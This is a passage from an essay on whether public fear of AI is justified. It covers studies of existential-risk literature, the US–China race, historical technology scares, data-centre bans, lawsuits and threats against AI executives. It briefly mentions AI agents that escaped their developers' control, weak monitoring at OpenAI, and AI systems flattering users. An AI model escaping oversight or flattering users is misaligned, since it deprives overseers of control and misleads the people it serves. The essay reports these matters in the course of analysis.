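Narayanan takes concerns about control seriously. He thinks "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement, could upset the balance that keeps humans in charge, and he suggests regulating it directly. In the keynote he says a future in which AI owns and runs companies would be catastrophic for dignity and democracy, even if the AI were perfectly aligned. The argument that AI is a normal technology is therefore a good reason to worry less about sudden mass unemployment. It is a much weaker reason to worry less about whoever controls the laboratory, and Narayanan, its best-known defender, doesn't use it for that purpose.

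### Eighty-one papers about catastrophe

Another complaint is that predictions of disaster rest on untested assumptions. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for such assumptions in the academic literature on AI and existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. They searched two large research databases in September 2024 and, after removing duplicates and irrelevant work, had 81 peer-reviewed papers. At least two of the three researchers read each paper.

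They criticised many papers for describing AI as a rival to humans, and a considerable number for assuming that it would become conscious or self-aware without showing how. Few papers defined artificial general intelligence properly. Many calculated the chances of events that have never happened. One put the chance of artificial general intelligence within a few years at 5%, and assumed that it would threaten humanity's existence as soon as somebody built it. Almost no paper discussed the chips, money or politics that AI depends on.

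Bareis and colleagues borrow the term "wishful worries" for fears like these, meaning worries about problems that would be nice to have instead of today's real ones. They approve of one exception in their sample, a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, which argues that rapid, sustained growth in machine intelligence is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. Thorstad points out that chips are getting harder to improve and that each new discovery takes more research.

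An argument with weak premises can still have a true conclusion. Suppose a catastrophe requires five independent assumptions to be true, and each has a 50% chance. The chance that all five hold is 1 in 32, or about 3%, which is also the median AI specialist's estimate of extinction risk in the 2022 forecasting tournament. Untested assumptions are a good reason to reject a prediction of near-certain disaster, but they can still leave a risk that few people would accept when boarding an aeroplane.

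Some of the assumptions also aren't needed for AI to be dangerous. An AI system can do damage without being conscious, as the escaped agents did. The social conditions missing from the papers could increase the danger as well as reduce it. A shortage of chips might slow AI down, but rivalry between companies and states gives developers a reason to take less care. *Gradual Disempowerment* bases its whole case on institutions and incentives, so it is hard to accuse that paper of ignoring social conditions.

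There is also newer evidence. Bareis and colleagues finished their search two years before METR's study, and a study like METR's can test Thorstad's objection that research is getting harder. Anthropic's research has apparently sped up despite diminishing returns. This evidence covers one company over one year, with key parts redacted, so it falls short of what Thorstad asks for, but the older papers mostly had no observations at all.

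The warning about precision is still sound. Readers given an exact probability of doom should ask what would change the number and who would notice if it were wrong.

### Warnings as advertising

In *Fear of Democracy as Fear of Technology*, Malik (2024) argues that technology companies use fear to avoid scrutiny. Malik's example is H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, in which an educated elite responds to atomic war by founding a world government. King Egbert of England announces that "the governed will show their consent by silence". The "Egbert manoeuvre" is Malik's name for insisting that a technology is too dangerous for democratic control and must therefore belong to a select few.

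The main evidence comes from OpenAI, whose founders presented it as a charity that would develop AI openly for everyone. In an early email, co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Elon Musk that the company should become less open as AI advanced and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered, "Yup." OpenAI later cited the danger of misuse as its reason for secrecy.

Warning that a product might end the world can also advertise its power. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, discusses METR's report alongside Anthropic's flotation two weeks later, and calls the promise of an intelligence explosion part of the AI boom. Bareis and colleagues similarly accuse companies of promoting the idea of general intelligence to raise their value.

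The timing is awkward for Anthropic, but the details don't fit the advertising theory well. Salvaggio says Anthropic commissioned the report, but METR worked unpaid, although it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. METR found that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration". A company trying to advertise acceleration would be unlikely to understate it. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that would have made METR's finding more impressive. Some of the people who warn about AI also have nothing obvious to sell. Hinton, for example, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers.

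Motives are a poor guide to whether a claim is true. Tobacco companies had a financial reason to say, falsely, that smoking was safe, but car makers also have a financial reason to say, truthfully, that their brakes work. The same applies to sceptics' motives. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens suspects that the essay by Narayanan and Kapoor appeals to people mainly because they would like it to be true. That may be right, but it isn't evidence about AI.

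Malik's point about secrecy still holds. If companies can use real dangers as a reason to keep knowledge to themselves, people have more reason to worry about concentrated control. Anthropic's redactions and the undisclosed cryptographic weaknesses both show how hard it is for outsiders to tell a good reason for secrecy from a convenient one. But Malik's confidence in 2024 that AI models had "negligible understanding of the real world" looks much less justified after two and a half more years of progress.

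### Does talk of extinction crowd out other concerns?

Malik wants people to focus on surveillance, biased algorithms and disinformation, which already hurt people. Talk of extinction could plausibly distract from these harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Participants read headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, about its immediate harms, or about its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them more to begin with.

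This is the best direct evidence on the question, and it counts against the distraction argument as a claim about ordinary people, who seem able to worry about two things at once. Annenberg's results support the same conclusion, since privacy and jobs stayed near the top of Americans' concerns during a year full of warnings about extinction.

The experiments can't show what happens to institutions. A person can take on a new worry without worrying less about other things, but a parliamentary committee that spends time on rogue AI has less time for facial recognition. Bareis and colleagues are mostly concerned with this limited institutional attention. Even in institutions, the two subjects don't always compete. The European Union's AI Act has rules for AI in hiring and policing as well as for the most capable models. Incident reports, outside inspections and protection for whistleblowers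 would help with both kinds of harm.

### Is capitalism the real problem?

In *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, Schneier and Sanders imagine an AI assistant for doctors. It could give each doctor more time with patients, or it could let the managers of a five-doctor practice give all the patients to one doctor and dismiss the other four. The software is the same in both cases, and market incentives determine which happens.

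Sanders and the security expert Schneier conclude that society should "steer [AI] away from consolidating power and towards the public benefit" rather than try to slow it. They would tax AI companies' profits and redistribute them, enforce antitrust law, make companies pay for their energy use and environmental damage, and give corporations duties to people other than their main shareholders. They cite Apertus, a model that Swiss public institutions built with licensed data and hydropower, as proof that another approach is possible.

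If they are right, anxious workers blame the wrong culprit but are right about the danger, because losing a job to a manager's decision about AI is as bad as losing it to AI. The Irish Times' *AI has an awful image problem*, a column from the *Financial Times*, defends the Luddites, the English textile workers who resisted new machines in the early 19th century. It argues that they were rational because ordinary workers waited decades to benefit from the industrial revolution. Those workers were right to be anxious even though the machines could have made them richer under different rules. The economic argument therefore redirects anxiety about jobs and power but gives almost no reason to think it is unfounded.

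It also leaves out the fear that AI could be dangerous even without private owners. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in a state that had abolished private shareholders. A public laboratory could lose control of its agents for the same technical reasons as OpenAI did, and pressure to beat a rival country might replace pressure to beat a rival firm. Schneier and Sanders's own examples suggest that the two kinds of problem are hard to separate. For instance, Schneier and Sanders class AI's tendency to flatter users as a technological fault, but explain that developers don't fix it because users enjoy it.

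Apertus is a useful alternative for many purposes, but it doesn't change who builds the most advanced models. Its developers trained it on Alps, a Swiss supercomputer with about 10,750 AI chips, each roughly comparable to an H100. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using about 160 times as much computing power as Alps provides at the end of 2025. A public model that could compete with OpenAI's would need a much larger public budget, and would raise the question of who controls it on the public's behalf.

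### Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

Many opponents of a slowdown accept that AI is dangerous but think that slowing down would be more dangerous. They argue that if America slows down, China will continue and overtake it, that the leader will gain a lasting advantage, and that an authoritarian government will then have power over everybody else. This argument is serious, because a government that already censors its citizens' chatbots might well use stronger AI to control them, but it holds only if every step is true.

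China's intentions are mixed and partly unknown. Its 2017 national AI plan set the goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba have both named artificial general intelligence as an aim. But the government's more recent policy mostly emphasises using AI. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Schneier and Sanders likewise think China is betting on lean, open models that run on cheaper hardware and spread widely. China would probably not leave hundreds of thousands of advanced chips sitting in Hong Kong if it expected a single decisive breakthrough. Given this evidence and the warning in *Qiushi* about human survival, it is far from certain that Beijing would race ahead if Washington slowed down, and China's leaders may not have decided.

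Whether China would overtake the United States depends on how long the slowdown lasts. If American developers are eight months ahead and work at half speed for a year while Chinese developers carry on as before, the Americans lose six months and finish two months ahead. After a second year at that pace, they would be four months behind. The United States could therefore keep its lead through a short slowdown without China's agreement, but would lose it in a long one unless chip restrictions held China back further.

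The idea of a lasting advantage conflicts with the case for AI as a normal technology. Narayanan rejects comparisons with the Manhattan Project because no single capability "will unlock all of this economic potential". On that view, a country gains most by using AI well and loses little by being second to develop it, so people who expect AI's effects to be slow should be fairly relaxed about a Chinese lead. Those who try to calm the public but believe that the first country to build some future system will dominate the world already accept much of what the public fears.

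Both countries could also lose if a system escapes its developers' control, whichever country built it. How much weight this risk deserves depends on how an American would compare a Chinese victory with a disaster. In an invented example, racing gives the United States a 90% chance of finishing first, with a 30% chance of disaster whoever wins. Going slower gives it a 60% chance of finishing first, with a 10% chance of disaster whoever wins. A safe American victory is worth 1 and a disaster 0. If a safe Chinese victory is worth 0.2, racing has a slightly higher expected value, 0.64 against 0.61. If it is worth 0.5, going slower is better, at 0.72 against 0.67.

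With these numbers, supporters of racing need to show that Chinese leadership would be more than two-thirds as bad as a disaster. Someone who thinks disaster is unlikely at any speed could still favour racing, but the rivalry with China is not evidence that disaster is unlikely. The rivalry may be a reason to worry more, since a government that feels unable to stop is less likely to notice in time that it should.

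### Medical and scientific benefits

Delaying AI has drawbacks even if no rival exists. The *Financial Times* column describes AI as "an invention for inventing", which cuts the price of intelligence and could speed up discovery in every field. Thousands of start-ups already use it, some to look for new drugs. If AI will one day cure diseases, delaying it means more people will die of them.

This is a good argument about policy, but it doesn't show that the danger is small. In Fritz's case of the relative waiting for news after surgery, anxiety is fitting even if the operation was worth the risk.

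The harm from delay also depends on what people delay. Hospitals can keep using today's models while developers spend longer testing the next ones, and specialised biology software does not have to wait for a more capable general-purpose agent. If AI discovers a drug a year later, patients get it a year later, however long the trial takes. But if AI already suggests more drugs than researchers have the money and volunteers to test, a faster model would only add to the drugs waiting for trials.

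Cancer kills about 10 million people a year. Suppose, generously, that frontier AI would eventually halve that number, and that delaying AI by a year would delay this benefit by a year. The delay would then result in about 5 million more deaths, or about 0.06% of the world's population. If the delay also reduced the chance of human extinction by 0.06 percentage points, it would save as many lives, on average, as were lost.

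The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI this century at 0.38%. At that level, a year's delay would be worthwhile only if it removed about a sixth of the risk, which is a large reduction for one year. At the median AI specialist's estimate of 3%, it would have to remove only a fiftieth. The calculation leaves out smaller disasters and people not yet born, and including either would strengthen the case for delay. It also leaves out every benefit of AI except the cancer cure, and including the others would strengthen the case for speed.

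## What does public fear of a technology lead to?

Anxiety is prudent if it does more good than harm, and most of the good has to come from what people do about the threat. AI has worried the general public for only about three years, so older technologies are better evidence of what such fears lead to.

### Radio addicts and comic books

In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston studied hundreds of children and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Many parents would now be delighted if their children gave up their phones for radio plays. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, uses this example to introduce a pattern that she thinks repeats with each new technology:

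1. A technology becomes popular, and people blame it for some existing trouble, such as teenage violence.
2. Politicians gain attention by sharing the worry, but leave it to scientists to find a solution.
3. The scientists have no general theory to build on, so they ask about the new technology what their predecessors asked about the last one.
4. Before they can give useful advice, a newer technology arrives and the public starts worrying about that instead.

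Public fear of a technology can lead to restrictions that don't solve the problem blamed on it. In the 1950s, for example, the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency and helped bring about laws restricting them, but teenage aggression remained a problem.

The evidence is mixed on whether fear of AI will fade as people get used to it. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* suggests that at least some concerns may, as earlier concerns about portable cameras and privacy did. One reason to expect this is that people with personal experience of a technology are less likely to believe that it corrupts the young, as *What I didn’t grow up with is dangerous* found. Frequent users of AI are also less pessimistic about it than other people. But adults under 30, who have had chatbots since their teens or twenties, have become more worried about AI since 2023.

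Orben doesn't draw this conclusion. She complains that research is slow and wasteful, and she thinks someone will eventually invent a harmful technology. Her examples are mostly media that children use, which didn't raise fears of harms such as cyberattacks on hospitals. The usual list of panics is also biased, because people tend to call a fear a panic only after it has proved empty. The list leaves out asbestos and leaded petrol, although people worried about those too. A fairer test needs to include technologies that could cause physical harm, and fears that proved right as well as wrong.

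### Baby teeth and spray cans

In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll that was two and a half times as powerful as its designers expected. Fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one crew member died. Parents elsewhere learned that radioactive strontium from such tests was getting into milk, and that children's bones store it as they do calcium. In St Louis, scientists and volunteers collected hundreds of thousands of baby teeth and showed that the strontium in them had risen as testing increased.

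The danger to any one child was small. At its peak in 1963, fallout added about 5% to the radiation that an average person receives from nature each year. But it reached nearly everyone on Earth, and American health agencies later estimated that it might eventually cause about 11,000 extra cancer deaths in the United States alone. In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to test nuclear weapons only underground. Fear of fallout was only one cause, since the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both superpowers the year before. Their weapons designers could keep testing underground, so the two countries gave up little by agreeing, and the agreement hardly slowed the arms race.

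In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. Fear of ozone loss led many Americans to stop buying aerosols, although nobody had yet observed serious damage and manufacturers called the theory speculative. The US government banned most uses of CFCs in spray cans in 1978, seven years before British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

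The fear was well founded. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries have since phased out about 99% of ozone-destroying chemicals, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the treaty will prevent about 2.3 million deaths from skin cancer among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. According to a 1997 study for the Canadian government, the treaty would cost $235 billion worldwide by 2060 and bring roughly twice that in benefits to fishing, farming and materials, not counting health benefits.

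### Reactors and rice

The public's fear of nuclear power is harder to defend, because air pollution from coal kills several hundred times as many people as nuclear power does for the same amount of electricity. People did have some reason to fear meltdowns and cancer. The Chernobyl explosion of 1986 killed about 30 workers and firefighters within months, and United Nations agencies estimated that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people might eventually die from the radiation.

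After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany shut eight reactors almost at once and closed the last three in 2023. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha found that coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost power in the first years. They estimated that the policy cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly because of deaths from dirtier air. One defence of the fear is that it helped make nuclear power safe, since worried voters wanted thick containment buildings and resident inspectors. That is a good argument for the precautions, but not for closing reactors that already had them, as Germany did.

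People feared that genetically modified crops would cause illness, damage nature and give a few companies control of the food supply. The US National Academies reviewed about 900 studies in 2016 and found no good evidence that eating these crops was riskier than eating ordinary ones. The environmental fear was partly right, because weeds evolved resistance to the herbicide that farmers spray on many of the crops. The fear of corporate control was largely right, since a handful of companies now sell most of the world's commercial seed.

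The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops between 1998 and 2004, and its farmers still grow very few. In 2002 Zambia refused modified maize as food aid while millions of its people were short of food. The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life because of a decade's delay to Golden Rice, a crop designed to prevent vitamin A deficiency. Opponents weren't solely to blame for the delay, because early versions of the rice contained little of the nutrient. Still, these policies mainly addressed the fear with the least evidence behind it.

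### The year-2000 bug

Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they would mistake 2000 for 1900. People feared blackouts, bank failures and accidental missile launches. Engineers could confirm that the fault was real by setting a computer's clock forward and watching it fail. Governments and businesses spent an estimated $300 billion to $600 billion on repairs, and very little went wrong when 2000 began. One of the more serious failures was at a British hospital, where a computer miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women the wrong risk of having a child with Down's syndrome.

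Sceptics noticed that Italy and Russia had prepared much less and had hardly any more trouble. The comparison is imperfect because both countries depended less on old computers and benefited when foreign suppliers repaired their software. But it suggests that many organisations could have fixed minor faults as they appeared. People were right to fear errors but probably wrong to fear a general collapse, and some of the money was wasted.

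### Why a disaster averted looks like a false alarm

If people take precautions and nothing happens, it is hard to tell whether the precautions worked or the danger was imaginary. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a danger is real, and that a real danger causes a disaster 90% of the time if nobody acts but only 5% of the time if people take precautions. If nobody acts and no disaster follows, the chance that the danger was real falls to 9%. If people take precautions and no disaster follows, it falls only to 49%.

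The year-2000 bug became a byword for hysteria because most people remember the quiet outcome but not the repairs. A quiet year doesn't prove that the warnings prevented harm either, so other evidence is needed. For ozone, scientists could measure chlorine in the stratosphere and watch it fall after the treaty. For the year-2000 bug, they could compare countries that had prepared with countries that hadn't.

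The same difficulty will arise with AI. If Anthropic delays its next model by six weeks and the model turns out to be harmless, some people will say the delay was pointless and others will say it worked. Records of what the company found and fixed during those weeks would be much better evidence of whether the delay helped than the absence of harm after release.

### Being frightened and having something to do

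Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments on fear appeals, messages that try to change people's behaviour by frightening them. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 127 papers covering more than 27,000 people and found that those who saw a more frightening message were more persuaded than those who didn't, by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. At that size, a typical person who saw the more frightening message would be more persuaded than about 61% of those who didn't. Frightening messages had a larger effect when they also explained what to do about the danger.

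That average covers attitudes and intentions as well as behaviour, which is harder to change. *Threatening communication*, a stricter meta-analysis, included only six studies, all of which measured behaviour and varied the threat independently of people's ability to deal with it. A stronger threat changed behaviour only when people had an effective response they felt able to carry out (*d* = 0.31), and giving people such a response changed behaviour only when the threat was high (*d* = 0.71).

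Other reviews also find that frightening people is easier than changing what they do. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) found that threatening road-safety messages frightened people a great deal but had no significant effect on how they drove in laboratory tests. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* covers 54 articles, only one of which measured whether people got vaccinated. That study compared tetanus flipcharts with and without a frightening element and found no difference in how many people had the injection.

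The psychologist Dolores Albarracín, one of Tannenbaum's co-authors, points out in the American Psychological Association's *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015) that the experiments compare people who saw more and less frightening messages, not frightened people with calm ones. She advises against relying on fear alone and expects that teaching people the skills they need will usually work better. The experiments also mostly concern personal habits that people can change on their own, such as smoking, rather than goals that require people to act together, such as slowing down OpenAI.

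Even so, the historical cases fit the findings fairly well. A shopper who was afraid for the ozone layer could buy a roll-on deodorant, and manufacturers could develop substitutes for CFCs. Ron Theusch, the truck driver who said there was nothing he could do to control AI, has no similar way to act on his fear. If the experiments are a guide, frightening him more would change little except how he feels.

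### Data centres

A data centre is one part of the AI industry that a small town can refuse. Greenwood (2026) reports in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* that Americans had voted on 47 local ballot measures about data centres by 4 November, and that 46 of the results favoured tighter controls. Six days after the midterm elections, the council in Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5–0 to extend a ban on new data centres until June 2027.

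The movement had been growing for months. By August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause data centre construction, according to Aton's *Coming to a county near you* (2026). CalMatters' *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (2026) counted at least 26 resolutions, pauses or bans that Californian communities had passed or proposed since June. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) notes that some governments now act before any company has proposed a project. New York has started a statewide pause on very large data centres.

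Many of these decisions have little to do with fear of AI itself. Jamie Jeffrey, the mayor of Lochbuie, Colorado, explains the town's five-year ban in *My Town Passed a Data Center Moratorium. Yours Can, Too* (2026), writing that a single large data centre can use as much water as the entire town. That is a sensible reason for a dry town to refuse one, but the ban doesn't make AI any safer, because the company can build in the next county and train the same model there.

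Local bans could still slow AI if enough places adopted them, but they would hold back a hospital's image-reading software along with the next frontier model. Many are temporary, which counts in their favour. Edmond can let its ban lapse next summer, whereas Germany would find it very hard to reopen its reactors. Orben, drawing on the technology scholar David Collingridge, recommends decisions that governments can monitor and correct, because proof of harm often comes when a technology is too entrenched to change.

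### The midterms and the courts

Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that Democrats won back control of Congress in November and have stressed the need to regulate AI. Anxiety about AI is a poor explanation for the victory, because so few voters had named AI as a top issue that summer. It probably had more influence on what candidates promised. The industry also tried to influence candidates. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 to oppose strict rules, and Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports regulation.

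Nine days after the election, four non-profits filed their suit to halt frontier development. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, according to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026). In their complaint, they cite cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own statements that the technology might someday destroy humanity. They also object that the companies treat the development of unsafe products "as inevitable", which they say no other industry may do.

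A judge is unlikely to shut down five of the world's largest AI developers under a consumer protection law. But the plaintiffs might obtain useful information without winning. If the case survives the companies' first attempts to have it dismissed, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents and question executives under oath. The emails in which OpenAI's staff warned about poor monitoring became public only because somebody gave them to a newspaper.

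People also protested in the streets against data centres, including in Imperial, California, in July and in Kenilworth, New Jersey, in October. Protests like these cost a company very little directly, but they show a council that voters will remember its decision. The protesters' anxiety is the kind that gets Mara to the meeting in the dam example.

### Threats and violence

A few people have turned to violence or threats. On 10 April somebody tried to firebomb Sam Altman's house. Police charged a Texas man with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he pleaded not guilty. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reports that officers found a manifesto calling for the killing of AI companies' chief executives and investors. Five days later, a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard he needed to warn someone that one of the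 company's executives was "going to be killed". San Francisco police have responded to several threats against employees of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Threats against AI companies do harm even when no one carries them out. Il Post's *Le minacce contro le aziende di AI sono in aumento* (2026) reports that AI companies are now spending millions of dollars to protect their executives. Some of the people under threat are ordinary staff. Violence also doesn't help the cause of AI's critics. Frightening a safety researcher into leaving makes the company more careless, and an attack lets opponents of regulation present every critic as dangerous.

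Most critics of AI reject such methods. Many organisations concerned about AI distanced themselves from the attack, according to The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group. The group found that hostile online commentary often focused on the idea that AI would concentrate wealth among a few dozen people while elected officials did nothing. *Beyond Misuse*, an article in a West Point journal on terrorism, argues that AI is disrupting work and authority in ways that have preceded political violence.

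The industry's language may add to the risk of violence. In *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, Combs (2026) reports experts' view that describing AI as both disruptive and inevitable can make people desperate. This fits the research on fear appeals, since a frightening message is unlikely to produce a useful response if it leaves people no way to act. A public vote, a court case or a real chance to change a law gives angry people an alternative to violence. But one attack and a series of threats are too few to show what causes such violence, and tens of millions of people have the same worries without hurting anyone.

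### The cost of worrying

Fear of a technology can harm people who are in little danger from it. Chernobyl's fallout posed very little risk to unborn children in Greece, but a 1987 study estimated that frightened couples there had ended about 2,500 otherwise wanted pregnancies. In 2005 a group of United Nations agencies and governments concluded that the damage to mental health was the largest public health problem the accident had created. Some of those affected had lost their homes, but many had also heard for years that they were doomed.

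No one has measured the effect of anxiety about AI so carefully, but a rough calculation shows how much good it would have to do to be worthwhile. About 38% of American adults, or 100 million people, say they are very concerned. If each of them spends ten unpleasant minutes a week worrying about AI, that comes to about 870 million hours a year, or roughly 100,000 years of life. A disaster that killed a million people who would each have lived another 40 years would take away 40 million years of life. The worry would therefore save as much life, on average, as it uses up if it cut the yearly chance of such a disaster by a quarter of a percentage point.

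This estimate deliberately gives the harm of anxiety a lot of weight by counting a minute of worry as just as bad as a minute of lost life. But it leaves out sleepless nights and students who abandon a career they would have enjoyed. A reduction of a quarter of a percentage point is plausible if worried voters get a good safety law passed, though it is hard to see how reading alarming headlines alone could produce one.

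Treating all this worry as an illness would also be wrong. *Psychology needs to get tired of winning*, which discusses the COVID-19 pandemic, warns that announcing a mental health crisis can make normal reactions to stress look like disorders. Most people are resilient, and someone who worries briefly about AI and then carries on with their day doesn't need treatment.

### Can fear give the powerful more power?

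Nuclear weapons show how fear can concentrate control. In 1946 Congress put nearly all American nuclear research under a single government commission, and the law made information about atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it. Bomb designs were kept from spreading for good reasons, but the commission also ran the tests, and it assured the public that fallout was harmless when outsiders had little data of their own. The baby teeth were valuable partly because parents could mail them to a laboratory without the commission's permission.

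Frontier developers now give similar reasons for withholding evidence, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's findings. Governments can also use public alarm to justify extraordinary measures. In November, Trump said that his team had secretly threatened to arrest the head of a leading AI company. Wilkins (2026) cautions in *Trump Says He Secretly Threatened to Arrest the Head of a Top AI Lab* that this may not be true. If it is true, even people who want the state to restrain these companies should be uneasy, because a president who can secretly threaten a careless executive can do the same to one who refuses to help with surveillance.

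Fear of AI's critics can have the same effect. In September, *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) reported on the company's plans. A company whose staff receive death threats has good reason to watch for more, but monitoring activism in general would also cover people who only want stricter laws. Gadget Review's *Why the FBI Now Sees “AI Criticism” as Domestic Terrorism* describes security agencies doing something similar and quotes Spencer Reynolds, a civil rights lawyer, who objects to treating "strong opinions as precursors to violence". In AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change — with violence*, researchers warn that monitoring peaceful protesters could push more of them towards violence.

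Even well-meant precautions can favour the companies that already lead. A survey of six large seed companies found that bringing a new modified crop trait to market between 2008 and 2012 cost an average of $136 million, of which about $35 million went on meeting regulations. Few universities can afford that, so public fear of corporate seed probably helped the corporations keep control of it. Bans on new data centres could similarly make the existing ones more valuable, and five American companies own most of the computing power in those.

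But fear of fallout had the opposite effect. It encouraged independent scientists to take their own measurements, and it led to a treaty that restricted the three governments with the most bombs. Other countries didn't have to trust those governments to comply, because they could detect an atmospheric explosion by sampling the air. A secret training run leaves no such trace, which is one reason a treaty on AI would be harder to check.
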